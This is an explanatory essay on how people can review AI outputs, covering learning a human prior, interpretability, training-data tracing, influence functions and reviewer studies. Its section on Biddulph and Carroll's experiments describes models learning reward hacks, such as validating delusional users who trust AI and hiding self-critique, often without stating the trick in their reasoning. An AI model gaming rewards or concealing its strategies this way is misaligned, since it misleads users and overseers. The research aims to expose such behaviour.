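But these concepts fit into a short phrase, and Ellis deliberately left out concepts that depend on perception, such as "dog". A realistic Z would contain many statements, and judging them together is much harder. If Z makes 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. A person who finds every page convincing probably wouldn't guess that the chance is so low. If even one statement is certainly false, the probability that all of Z is true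 is zero.

People also can't work out how plausible a whole set of statements is by judging a few at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* illustrates this with a four-sided die, and a similar example uses two sets of statements about a roll. The first set is "it's 1 or 2", "it's 1 or 3" and "it's 1 or 4". The second is "it's 1 or 2", "it's 1 or 3" and "it's 2 or 3". In both sets, any two statements are true together with probability 1/4. But all three are true together with probability 1/4 in the first set and never in the second. Someone who could consider only two statements at a time would think the sets equally plausible.

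Christiano and Barnes's partial answer is that the search only requires judging whether a change makes Z more or less plausible, not an absolute figure for Prior(Z). A person can often make that judgment about a single edited sentence. Barnes wasn't sure how serious the remaining difficulty is, but it gets worse if Z is too large for anyone to read.

### The imitator has biases of its own

The imitator f is a neural network, so it has a strange prior of its own. A reader asked Christiano whether the scheme had just moved the problem to f. Christiano answered that people can label as many randomly chosen new questions as they like, and that networks do fine when they train on a random sample of the cases they will face. The strange prior mostly matters when the training cases differ from those the network will face.

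Another reader thought this was hasty. Suppose a model trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. If each of its answers has a 1 in 10N chance of being catastrophic, then for large N it has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that random sampling guarantees good answers only on average, and that rare failures need another remedy. He also accepted that f would be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake.

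He argued in defence that developers who rely on an ordinary network may not know whether a given answer is good or bad. With Z, they can ask a person who has read it. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls this property *verifiability*.

The imitator f matters less when a reviewer reads Z and reaches a verdict personally, because f plays no part in that verdict. But f did help choose Z, and the search could settle on a text that scores well only because f reads it differently than a person would. This is one reason for Barnes's retraining step. A reviewer could also test Z directly by using it to predict the hidden answers to 200 random training examples and checking whether the predictions are about as good as f estimated.

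### Searching through text

Small adjustments to the weights train a network efficiently, but text can't be adjusted this way because a word like "fluffy" can't be made 1% larger. Trying every text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of 100 words.

In 2020, Christiano suggested having people write candidate Zs or edit the current one, training a model to imitate their suggestions, and searching among the texts the model produces. This now looks like a good guess, because language models have proved useful for suggesting hypotheses. Ellis's system closely matched people's judgements about numbers using 50 to 100 suggestions from a language model, while an earlier model of the same game used more than 5,000 hypotheses. The match was poor when the language model wasn't given the examples. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language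 and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) also found language models effective at proposing and revising rules, although they weren't consistently better than chance at choosing which experiment to run next.

Each of these searches was for a single rule. Finding several pages that explain a huge and varied collection is a much bigger job, and Ellis doubted whether this approach would scale to complex systems of rules.

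### What researchers have built

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a working version of the full scheme. Barnes told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she and her colleagues had a direction that seemed right but nothing in mind that seemed likely to work. *Notes on Learning the Prior* has a subsection called "Is it time to give up?" and leaves the question open.

Several projects contain parts of the scheme. Ellis's system has a human prior and readable hypotheses, but it tests each hypothesis by translating it into computer code, whereas Christiano would have a person, or an imitation of one, make the prediction. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) describes a system that stores everything it learns as readable text. A language model rewrites the text as it sees more data and explains each change. People can write their prior knowledge into the text, which is a looser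 use of a human prior than scoring every candidate on its plausibility.

The recent method closest to Christiano's scheme is one that *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested on language models. One model attempts a batch of tasks while following written instructions and receives a reward for each answer. A second model uses the instructions, answers and rewards to rewrite the instructions. The method keeps the new version for further testing if it earns more reward on the same batch. The instructions hold what the system learns, and the weights don't change. Unlike in Christiano's scheme, an AI follows the instructions, and the score is the reward alone, with no term for human plausibility.

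Biddulph and Carroll deliberately used flawed rewards. In one task, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. Notes on past conversations showed whether each user was sceptical of AI or trusted it uncritically, and the model was rewarded for agreeing with the trusting users. The method found this trick and put it into written instructions. One set told the model to debunk the idea if the user consults professionals and to validate it if the user acts on advice "without review". Other models learned the same trick through reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to increase the reward, but they mentioned it less consistently in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

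Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model, standing in for a human editor, delete the instructions that described the trick. The models cheated less, and their answers improved by the standard the researchers actually cared about. The editor partly replaced the missing human prior by rejecting a rule that scored well but no sensible person would endorse.

Readable text can still have effects that a reader doesn't expect. Biddulph's post about the work, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, describes cases in which the deletion missed harmful instructions. For example, an innocent-looking instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph thinks a person could probably catch such instructions, because each run produces only one set.

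### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph thinks better methods could narrow the gap, but that some strategies may be inherently hard to express in language.

Barnes had raised the same problem with the huskies. People learn to recognise a breed much more easily from a few examples than from a description. Those who check a photograph against a written list of features may do worse than a network, or than people who have seen a lot of dogs. Barnes proposes putting pictures in Z as well, such as a diagram of each breed's main characteristics.

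Code might also help. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) found that a mixture of natural language and code best explains how people form and test hypotheses. Ellis had found that hypotheses in English matched people's judgements about numbers much better than hypotheses in code alone, so code is probably more useful added to plain text than replacing it.

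Diagrams help people label photographs of dogs because people are good at seeing. To show what happens without that ability, Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs from text alone. The instructions would be extremely long, because they would have to explain how to go through the image pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are. Everyone is in roughly this position with protein folding. AlphaFold is a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, and Barnes said on AXRP that writing out everything it learned in training would be "horribly inefficient" and that people would have no idea what it meant.

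When good text is this hard to find, it becomes attractive to use a bad Z that only gives an instruction to copy the output of a certain large neural network. This Z fits the training data very well, but the reviewer learns nothing from it. Barnes wants the human prior to penalize it, but as in the husky example, enough data can outweigh the prior. Suppose people give "copy the network" a log prior of −100, and copying gives each label a probability of 0.99. It would overtake the wolf-like rule after about 1,940 pictures and the white-pixel rule after about 2,940.

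Barnes hopes that whenever a network contains structure that people could understand, a Z with that structure written out will beat one with an instruction to trust the network. This requires Z to be able to hold nearly everything the network has learned. Christiano originally imagined that this might take a text far larger than the network, which another model would produce piece by piece. He later concluded instead that Z would have to reflect the structure of the network. Barnes had already suggested one way to do this, by making Z a neural network with written notes on what its parts do.

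## Extracting readable information from a trained model

Christiano's scheme would turn training data into readable text, but reviewers usually work with a model that someone else has already trained. They can study its internal workings or trace its outputs back to the training text. Developers can also help by teaching the model new skills through written instructions, which people can read, instead of through more training.

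### Learning from a model without using it

*Microscope AI* is a proposal to learn from a trained model. As Barnes paraphrases it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, developers train a network, then use interpretability tools (tools for finding out what happens inside a network) to examine what it has learned. People then use this knowledge to do the task themselves, without ever using the model directly.

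Extracting readable information from a trained model gives a person knowledge about the subject. OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons and layers of several image networks respond to, is an early example. According to Barnes, the team that made it learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by playing with it. If one of them noticed that a network separates two similar breeds by ear shape, they could then sort photographs the same way without the network.

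A claim like this is fairly easy to test because it is now a claim about dogs. The person can try it on photographs of dogs whose breed they already know, or ask a breeder. They need to test it because the tools only show what the network responds to. If the network had learned to recognise huskies by the snow in the photographs, someone who knew nothing about dogs could study it carefully and learn the same mistake.

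Testing matters even more if a person uses knowledge extracted from a model to check that model's outputs. A radiologist who checked a mammography model using a warning sign learned from it would tend to repeat the model's errors, so the radiologist would first have to confirm the sign on patients whose later diagnoses are on record.

Barnes sees two safety benefits in microscope AI. Nobody has to deploy anything resembling an agent, and people can inspect each concept before relying on it. But people have to do all the work. A radiologist who had learned everything a mammography model could teach would still have to read every mammogram. The approach also requires access to the weights, and it fails for knowledge that has no human counterpart.

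### A network with notes attached

Barnes's own suggestion is to keep using the network and add written notes on what its parts do. One note might be "neuron 327 indicates dog ears", and another "the final neuron indicates a husky". Developers would adjust the weights and the notes together, using the same kind of score as for Z. They could start from a network already trained on the labelled photographs, since it would probably contain useful detectors for things like ears and tails.

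For each photograph, the reviewer would see which parts of the network had responded. If the detectors for a fluffy coat, pointy ears and a tail all responded, the reviewer would have a reason to label the dog a husky. This is assisted review, because the network interprets the photograph. The notes are much shorter than a full written explanation because the reviewer doesn't need to know how the ear detector works. Even Barnes's blind labeller could use detectors like these.

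But the notes may be false. Barnes's example is a snow detector described in its note as a husky detector. Every husky in the training photographs is on snow, so a person who trusted the note would label all of them correctly, and no test on those photographs would reveal the mistake.

Barnes hopes people would catch it by using their prior. A person could look at the connections and see that a strong signal from a snow detector sets off the "husky detector" with no contribution from the ears, tail or coat. That is not a plausible way to recognise a dog, so the person would give this combination of network and notes a low score.

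This works only if the notes on the earlier parts are true. If the snow detector were labeled "fluffy white coat", the connections would look sensible. The reviewer could still test the notes by giving the network two pictures, one of an empty snowy field and one of a husky on grass. If the "husky detector" responds to the field but not to the dog, its note is false. But the reviewer would have to think of snow as a possible explanation, and would have to run tests like this for a huge number of notes in a large network.

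### What people can read inside a model in 2026

No one can yet produce a complete and reliable set of notes for a leading model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

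About a decade ago, researchers inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked brackets, quotation marks or the length of a line. By mid-2024 they had progressed to using *sparse autoencoders* on models with billions of weights. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites the activity in part of a model as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. A feature is more likely than a single neuron to correspond to one thing that a person can name, because a neuron often responds to several things.

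These names can be wrong in the same way as Barnes's husky note, and the lists of features also have faults. Barez and colleagues discuss features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. If two runs on the same model produce different lists, a reviewer can't assume that either list contains the concepts the model uses.

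Researchers also have to distinguish information present in a model from information that affects its answers. For instance, they might be able to work out a patient's age from the internal activity of a mammography model, even if age makes no difference to the model's verdict. To find out whether age matters, they have to change that activity and see whether the verdict changes.

Barez and colleagues think it's still unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that ordinary testing misses. One risk they discuss is that a partial or incorrect understanding could create false confidence. For now, interpretability can give a reviewer useful leads about a model's answer, but rarely a full explanation.

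### Matching an output to the training text

A reviewer can also look for the training text behind an output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents the first system that does this within seconds for the whole training set of a large language model. It works on OLMo, a family of models with open training data. One of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At one document per second, a person would need about 100 years to look through them.

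1. Before anyone asks a question, the software sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows it. To look up a passage, it goes to the place where that passage would belong in the sorted list. The neighbouring entries show how much of the passage appears in the training text.
2. The system finds the longest stretches of the model's response that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
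3. It keeps the most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens in the response. To measure how unusual a stretch is, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens, so long stretches with rare words do best.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well their words match the question and the response.

In a test on 98 conversations, this took an average of 4.46 seconds per response. The reviewer sees the response with the matching phrases highlighted, along with the documents that contain them and often a link to the original web page.

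Anyone can confirm a match by reading the document, but Liu and colleagues warn that the document may not have caused the output and that people shouldn't treat it as supporting evidence. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system found the same words in OLMo's training data. A reviewer can open one of the matching documents and judge whether it's a good source. But the system would also have found a match if OLMo had repeated a false claim from a bad website.

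Matches are therefore especially useful for showing which sources *can't* serve as independent confirmation, because the model may have copied from them.

The documents are only moderately relevant on average. An AI judge rated them from 0 to 3, averaging 1.82 for the first document shown and 1.50 for the first five. A human expert who rated an earlier version gave averages of 1.90 and 1.43. These ratings measure whether a document is on the same topic, so they don't show how often the system finds the text that influenced the model.

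Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. A method earned a full point for ranking the true source first, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points below another method, because each new name breaks the passage into short pieces that also appear in many other documents. OLMoTrace did better than the other method on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable.

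This makes tracing less useful for the problem of the copied painting, because a model can copy a text without leaving a long match if it changes a few words.

### Estimating which examples mattered

*Influence estimates* describe how the output would have changed if a particular example had been missing from the training data. Developers would have to retrain the model without that example to measure this exactly, then repeat the process for every other example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this infeasible. Most methods instead use *influence functions*, which come from statistics and estimate the effect without retraining.

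Suppose a model predicts how long a repair will take, and its training data is four repairs that took 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours. The single prediction that minimises the squared error is their average, 4 hours. Without the ten-hour repair, the prediction would be 2 hours.

An influence function would estimate this without computing the new average. It uses the rate at which the prediction changes as the ten-hour repair gains or loses weight in the training data, which is 10 − 4 = 6 hours per unit of weight. The repair has a quarter of the total weight, so removing it should lower the prediction by about 6 / 4 = 1.5 hours, to 2.5. The direction is right, but the estimated change is a quarter too small because the method assumes that this rate stays constant as the weight changes.

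For a neural network, the formula is:

influence = −∇M · H⁻¹ · ∇L

L is the model's error on the training example, and ∇L shows how that error would change if each weight increased slightly. M is a measure of the output, such as the error on a test question, and ∇M shows how M depends on each weight. H describes how the slope of the total training error changes as the weights change. Together, they are used to estimate how the weights would move if the example counted slightly more in training, and how that would affect the output.

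Barez and colleagues explain that the original version performs poorly in practice. It assumes that training has minimized the error, which is seldom exactly true, and H often has no stable inverse. Newer versions add a term that keeps the weights close to their current values.

H is also enormous, because it has a row and a column for every weight. One common shortcut treats each layer separately and approximates its part of H with two smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion numbers to two million. Another method, TracIn, avoids H by using copies of the model that developers saved during training. For each copy, it estimates whether training on the example would have helped with the test question.

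The reviewer receives a ranked list of training examples with a score for each. The reviewer cannot confirm a score by reading the example, as they could with an exact match. Researchers can test the scores by retraining models on random parts of the data and checking whether the scores predict the retrained models' outputs, but a reviewer can rarely do this for a large model.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, an ordinary text-search method, beats influence-style methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Simple similarity measures have also matched influence functions at classifying text. So a reviewer can't assume that the more complicated method is more accurate.

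*Under the Influence* (November 2026) points out that a training example may get a high influence score because it shares an unrelated feature with the output. Suppose a model refuses a request in French, and the reviewer wants to know where it learned to refuse. The top examples might score highly only because they are in French. Earlier evaluations on language models' pre-training data didn't explicitly check for this. *Under the Influence* does, by training one model with a set of examples that have the property being traced and another without them. Comparing the two confirms that the model learned the property from those examples, so researchers know which ones should get high scores.

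### Why outsiders can't trace a closed model

Both kinds of tracing need the full training data, and influence functions also need the model's weights. Liu and colleagues point out that the training data is often proprietary. Their system could work on any language model, but only if whoever runs the system has all of that model's training data.

An outside reviewer of a closed model could search the public web instead, but finding a sentence there wouldn't show that the model had trained on it. A developer could also let reviewers search its training data without publishing it. Reviewers could check any match by reading it, but if they found none, they would have to trust that the developer had included all the training data in the search.

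### Learning that stays in words

Developers can also keep what a model learns in written instructions, as Biddulph and Carroll did in the experiments on delusional users described earlier. In each round of GEPA, the method they used, the model Qwen3-30B-A3B attempts ten training tasks, and a stronger model, such as GPT-5.2, rewrites the instructions Qwen followed. If Qwen earns a higher average reward on the same ten tasks with the new instructions, the system tests them on 50 other tasks and adds them to a pool.

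For the next round, the system picks from the pool a version that did best on at least one of the 50 tasks. Versions that did best on more tasks are more likely to be picked. This selection method helps prevent one early success from taking over the search. When the budget runs out, the system selects the version with the highest average reward on the 50 tasks.

Biddulph and Carroll tested this in three settings, each with a deliberate flaw in the reward. In the *quiz*, half the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a black square next to it, and the model earned its reward by choosing that answer. In the *delusions* setting, the model earned more by agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically. In the *word chain*, it had to connect two words through common phrases and then list reasons each link might be invalid. An AI grader read the whole response,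 so honest criticism of its own links could lower the model's reward.

Biddulph and Carroll compared the written instructions with the reasoning that models wrote after learning the same tasks through reinforcement learning. They chose tricks that a model can carry out without reasoning in writing, because written reasoning is least likely to reveal these. Two people read samples of both kinds of text, all from cases in which the model had cheated. The table shows how many texts each reader thought stated the trick.

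| Setting | Written instructions | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 15 and 15 of 15 | 12 and 11 of 15 |
| Delusions | 11 and 11 of 15 | 1 and 4 of 15 |
| Word chain | 8 and 7 of 15 | 0 and 0 of 15 |

The samples are small, and half of each came from models that cheated less than 60% of the time. An AI judge's larger counts show a similar gap. In the word chain, among models that cheated more than 60% of the time, the instructions stated the trick in 93% of cases and the reasoning in 1%. The 93% is for runs in which the stronger model was told to look for tricks. Without that request, the figure was 32%, from a single run.

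The gap also depends on which judge reads the text. In the delusions setting, the judge found the trick in 45% of the reasoning texts from the models that cheated most. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that a different AI judge would have found it in about 75%. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning texts they both read, but on only 4% of the instructions, which are usually explicit about what the model should do.

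### Testing the instructions

A reviewer can test a line of the instructions by deleting it and seeing what the model does. In the word chain, deleting the lines about the trick reduced cheating from 47% to 25% of responses and raised answer quality from 0.39 to 0.49 out of 1.

The language model that did the deleting had been told which trick to look for. When it was given only a general definition of cheating, it did about as well in the other two settings, but the cheating rate in the word chain stayed at 43%. It had left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless unless the editor knows that every user asks for a critique. A human editor would also need to see some of the users' requests to catch these.

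Important lines can also be hard to find among the useless ones in long instructions. Biddulph and Carroll used a program that removed different pieces and kept the shorter versions that still earned a good reward. In all three settings, it could cut the text to less than half its length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter versions were just as likely to state the trick.

Even short, clear instructions may not match what the model does. Of the 56 sets of instructions that led to little cheating in the quiz, 30 told the model to cheat. Most of those 30 involved a fake earlier conversation in which the assistant had already given the wrong answer. The instructions told the model to repeat that answer, but the user requested that it not do so, and the model didn't reliably follow the instructions. When the researchers removed the user's request in one such case, the average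 reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

The instructions may also leave out habits the model already had. In an early version of the word chain, the model rarely criticised its own work whatever the instructions were, so they didn't need to mention the trick. Two reasonable instructions can also conflict. One set told the model never to use a weak link and always to keep the chain to three words. When it couldn't do both, the model typically used a weak link without disclosing it.

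The quiz appears to be the only setting where any instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts by the model, but its many small adjustments may help it find better strategies than GEPA's few large ones.

To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll showed the stronger model some answers from a "teacher" that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning. This raised the average reward by 0.18 out of 1 in the word chain but made no statistically significant difference in the other two settings. The same technique could help a reviewer describe an existing model's habits in words. But, as with the two rules for huskies on snow, instructions can reproduce the teacher's answers without matching its strategy.

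### Scoring what the reviewer is left with

The five-level scale in Seine Shintani's *AI to Learn 2.0* measures what Shintani calls *residual opacity*. A higher score means less dependence on the AI.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The AI has to generate the result again, or people accept its important claims solely on the AI's assurance |
| 1 | People have kept the output, but can only recover the core steps or reasons by returning to the AI |
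| 2 | Some of the steps or reasons are explicit, but the result still depends on the AI in at least one important way |
| 3 | The core use and justification don't need the AI, the evidence is accessible, and any minor gaps are stated |
| 4 | A suitable reviewer or test has used, inspected and revised the result without the AI, and has recorded what this covered |

Shintani requires a score of at least 3 before anyone accepts a result for its intended use. A reviewer who lacks the evidence to choose a score records U, for unknown, instead of assuming the worst. These thresholds are provisional, and Shintani has not yet tested whether different reviewers would give the same scores.

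Shintani doesn't score the methods in this section, but the wording of the scale suggests roughly these results:

| What the reviewer has | Likely score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fact learned through microscope AI | 3 if other evidence supports it | People can use and test it with the model switched off |
| A label from an annotated network | 2 | The notes give reasons, but the reviewer relies on the network's detectors |
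| An exact match in the training text | 3 for the claim that the words appear there | Anyone with the document can read them |
| An influence score | 2 | The method is explicit, but the score comes from the model's own weights |
| Optimised instructions | 3 if a person can follow them, otherwise 2 | The text is readable, but the model that follows it is still opaque |

The score depends on which claim the reviewer is checking. An exact match scores 3 as evidence that a sentence appears in the training data, but the claim that the sentence is true scores 0 if the reviewer has only the AI's assurance for it. An outside reviewer of a closed model would have to record a U for whether the sentence was copied from the training data.

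## Reaching a verdict: what to show the reviewer and in what order

A reviewer who has a model's answer, an explanation and all the relevant sources can still approve a wrong answer, partly because of the order in which they see this material.

The courts of Los Angeles provide a simple example. When a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the person never responds, the company can ask for a *default judgment*, a ruling in its favour without a trial. One thing the court has to check is that the company sued within four years of the last payment. Suppose an AI assistant reports that a claim is in time. A careful review would have five steps:

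1. *Form a view before seeing the answer.* The reviewer looks through the file and writes down when the last payment seems to have been.
2. *Consult the sources.* The reviewer reads the assistant's answer and opens the account statement it relies on.
3. *Compare.* If the two dates differ, the reviewer finds out why before choosing one.
4. *Look for what is missing.* The law also requires a sworn declaration that supports the date. If the assistant overlooked the fact that there isn't one, its answer won't mention it.
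5. *Record the reason.* The reviewer writes down the date, the page that shows it and the verdict.

Nobody seems to have tested all five steps together. There is some evidence for each, but it is much stronger for the second than for the fifth.

### Form a view before seeing the answer

People who see a wrong answer first often adopt it, an effect called *anchoring*. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

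| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so these figures show how people react to wrong advice, not how often real software gives it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller study of nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Experience helped here, but the mammogram results show that it doesn't always help enough.

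According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), reviewers are less likely to accept a wrong AI output (over-reliance) if they commit to their own answer before seeing it. But committing first doesn't reliably make people more accurate overall. One study found no significant difference in accuracy between reviewers answering before and after they saw the AI's output, and experts who had already committed to an answer were less likely to use the AI's advice even when the AI was more accurate. *Who Goes First?* (2022) cites another study where making a provisional prediction brought only marginal gains.

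*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases based on real patients. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant overall, but the AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

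That result counts against forming a view first, though the trial wasn't a clean test. In the group that answered first, the AI received the physician's answer together with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering that answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. The AI may therefore have repeated some physicians' own opinions back to them as a second opinion. A reviewer who forms a view first should not share it with the model.

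The first step also takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an essay-writing experiment in which people with enough time did best if they worked alone before using an AI, while people in a hurry did better with the AI from the start.

There is decent evidence that forming a view first protects people from wrong advice, but only weak evidence that it raises their average accuracy. I think the protection matters more for an independent judgement, because a reviewer who has already seen the answer can't easily tell whether they agree with it or have just absorbed it.

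Hiding the answer can be hard in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a programme in which the list of waiting images showed whether the AI had tagged each one as normal, before the radiologist opened any of them. Some radiologists read the "normal" images in the AI-supported software and then switched to other software for the rest.

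### Consult the sources

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what a reviewer should see next to an answer. An AI had extracted facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some of its answers with plausible wrong ones, so that about 30% were wrong. They asked 162 members of the American public, in three groups of 54, to mark each answer correct or incorrect.

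One group could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a text-search program ranked as most relevant. The last group saw an AI-written explanation and couldn't open the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
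| Wrong answers recognised (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

People who read explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, when only about 70% were right. Someone who compared only overall accuracy, confidence and speed would still choose explanations, because the groups didn't differ significantly on the first two and explanations were the fastest.

The last row of the table is an estimate from the two rows above it. Accepting a wrong answer raises the acceptance rate and lowers accuracy, so the gap between them shows how many wrong answers people recognised. With 30% of the answers wrong:

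share recognised = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanations, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.4, so these people missed roughly six in ten wrong answers. Their overall accuracy still looked respectable because they accepted nearly all the right answers. Irons and colleagues' own analysis confirms that this group did significantly worse on wrong answers than the other two.

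The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. The researchers asked the explaining AI to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check it. For some wrong answers, the AI explained why they were wrong instead. An AI that argued for and against each answer might do less harm. The participants also had no particular stake in getting the facts right, so professional reviewers might be more careful.

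The three paragraphs were a good compromise for simple facts. For answers that listed or summarised several things, accuracy was highest with the full article, although its lead over the paragraphs wasn't statistically significant. One likely reason is that the search used the answer's own words. If an answer lists two threats to an animal and leaves out a third, the search will tend to find paragraphs about the two it lists.

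### Why some explanations help and others don't

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. Some get people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the AI and how reliable it is, often by explaining its answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help much, and that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

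Their main example is a maze. If an AI says there is a way through and gives no reason, you have to trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it draws the path, you can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. You and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is worse at mazes than you are. You can quickly reject its bad paths and only have to solve those mazes yourself.

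Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which is less useful than evidence that lets people check it. Suppose an AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights may faithfully show its reasoning, but a few phrases can't establish that the whole review is positive, and this review goes on to call the film terrible. Highlighting works well if the question is where Einstein was born and the AI marks the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says Ulm, because that sentence is enough to confirm the answer.

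For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore care more about whether a person can use an explanation to check the answer than about whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. This is also why the radiologist described earlier could learn something from an old, stable shadow that had played no part in the program's reasoning.

Verification can work in one direction only. A path that runs through a wall is invalid, but it doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They expect a path to one exit to be of little help and the shortest paths to all three to be very useful. Even then, a person could compare the three lengths but would have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit.

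To support the thesis, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In 24 it didn't. In 21 of those, the person and the AI together failed to outperform the better of the two alone, and in the other three they succeeded both with and without the explanation. In all five results where the explanation allowed verification, the pair outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. But Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had come out, so the pattern is a good reason to take the thesis seriously and not really a test of it.

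Other studies fit the negative half of the thesis. *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* reports that optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis 81% of the time without AI, 75% when they saw an ambiguous AI diagnosis, and 68% when they also saw the AI's markings on the image. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't restore their accuracy.

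A July 2026 study of the court task described above supports the positive half. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it gives a recommendation, a short explanation and quotations from the case file. The software confirms that the quotations are in the file before showing them, and the reviewer can open the original page.

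Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and worked on 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. They sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Overall, correct advice improved their accuracy more than wrong advice reduced it.

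The students and the assistant together were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, as the thesis predicts, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The assistant helped most where someone had to search many pages for one fact, which takes much longer than checking a quoted line. It reduced errors on the balance owed on the debt by 62%.

This result looks like the opposite of what happened to the people who read AI explanations about threatened animals. The law students also read AI explanations, but they could consult the evidence directly. They also had training in the task, so the comparison doesn't show that access to the evidence explains the whole difference.

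The court study is limited as evidence about catching errors because its cases contained few real defects. Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer valid claims. Unaided students caught about 13 of the 19 defects concerning the debtor's address, and assisted students caught about 12. Each group caught half of the six defects in the record of who had owned the debt. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four.

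### Compare the two answers

A reviewer can use a citation to verify an answer only if they read the cited source correctly. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, an AI system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. 46 physicians each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

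Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The average hides two opposite effects, which become visible if you separate the questions CORA got right from those it got wrong. (Some of these counts come from subtracting the published ones.)

| | CORA right (644 answers) | CORA wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 | 48 |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 | 31 |

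CORA helped the physicians on average mainly because it was right so often. When it was wrong, they did better before they saw its answer.

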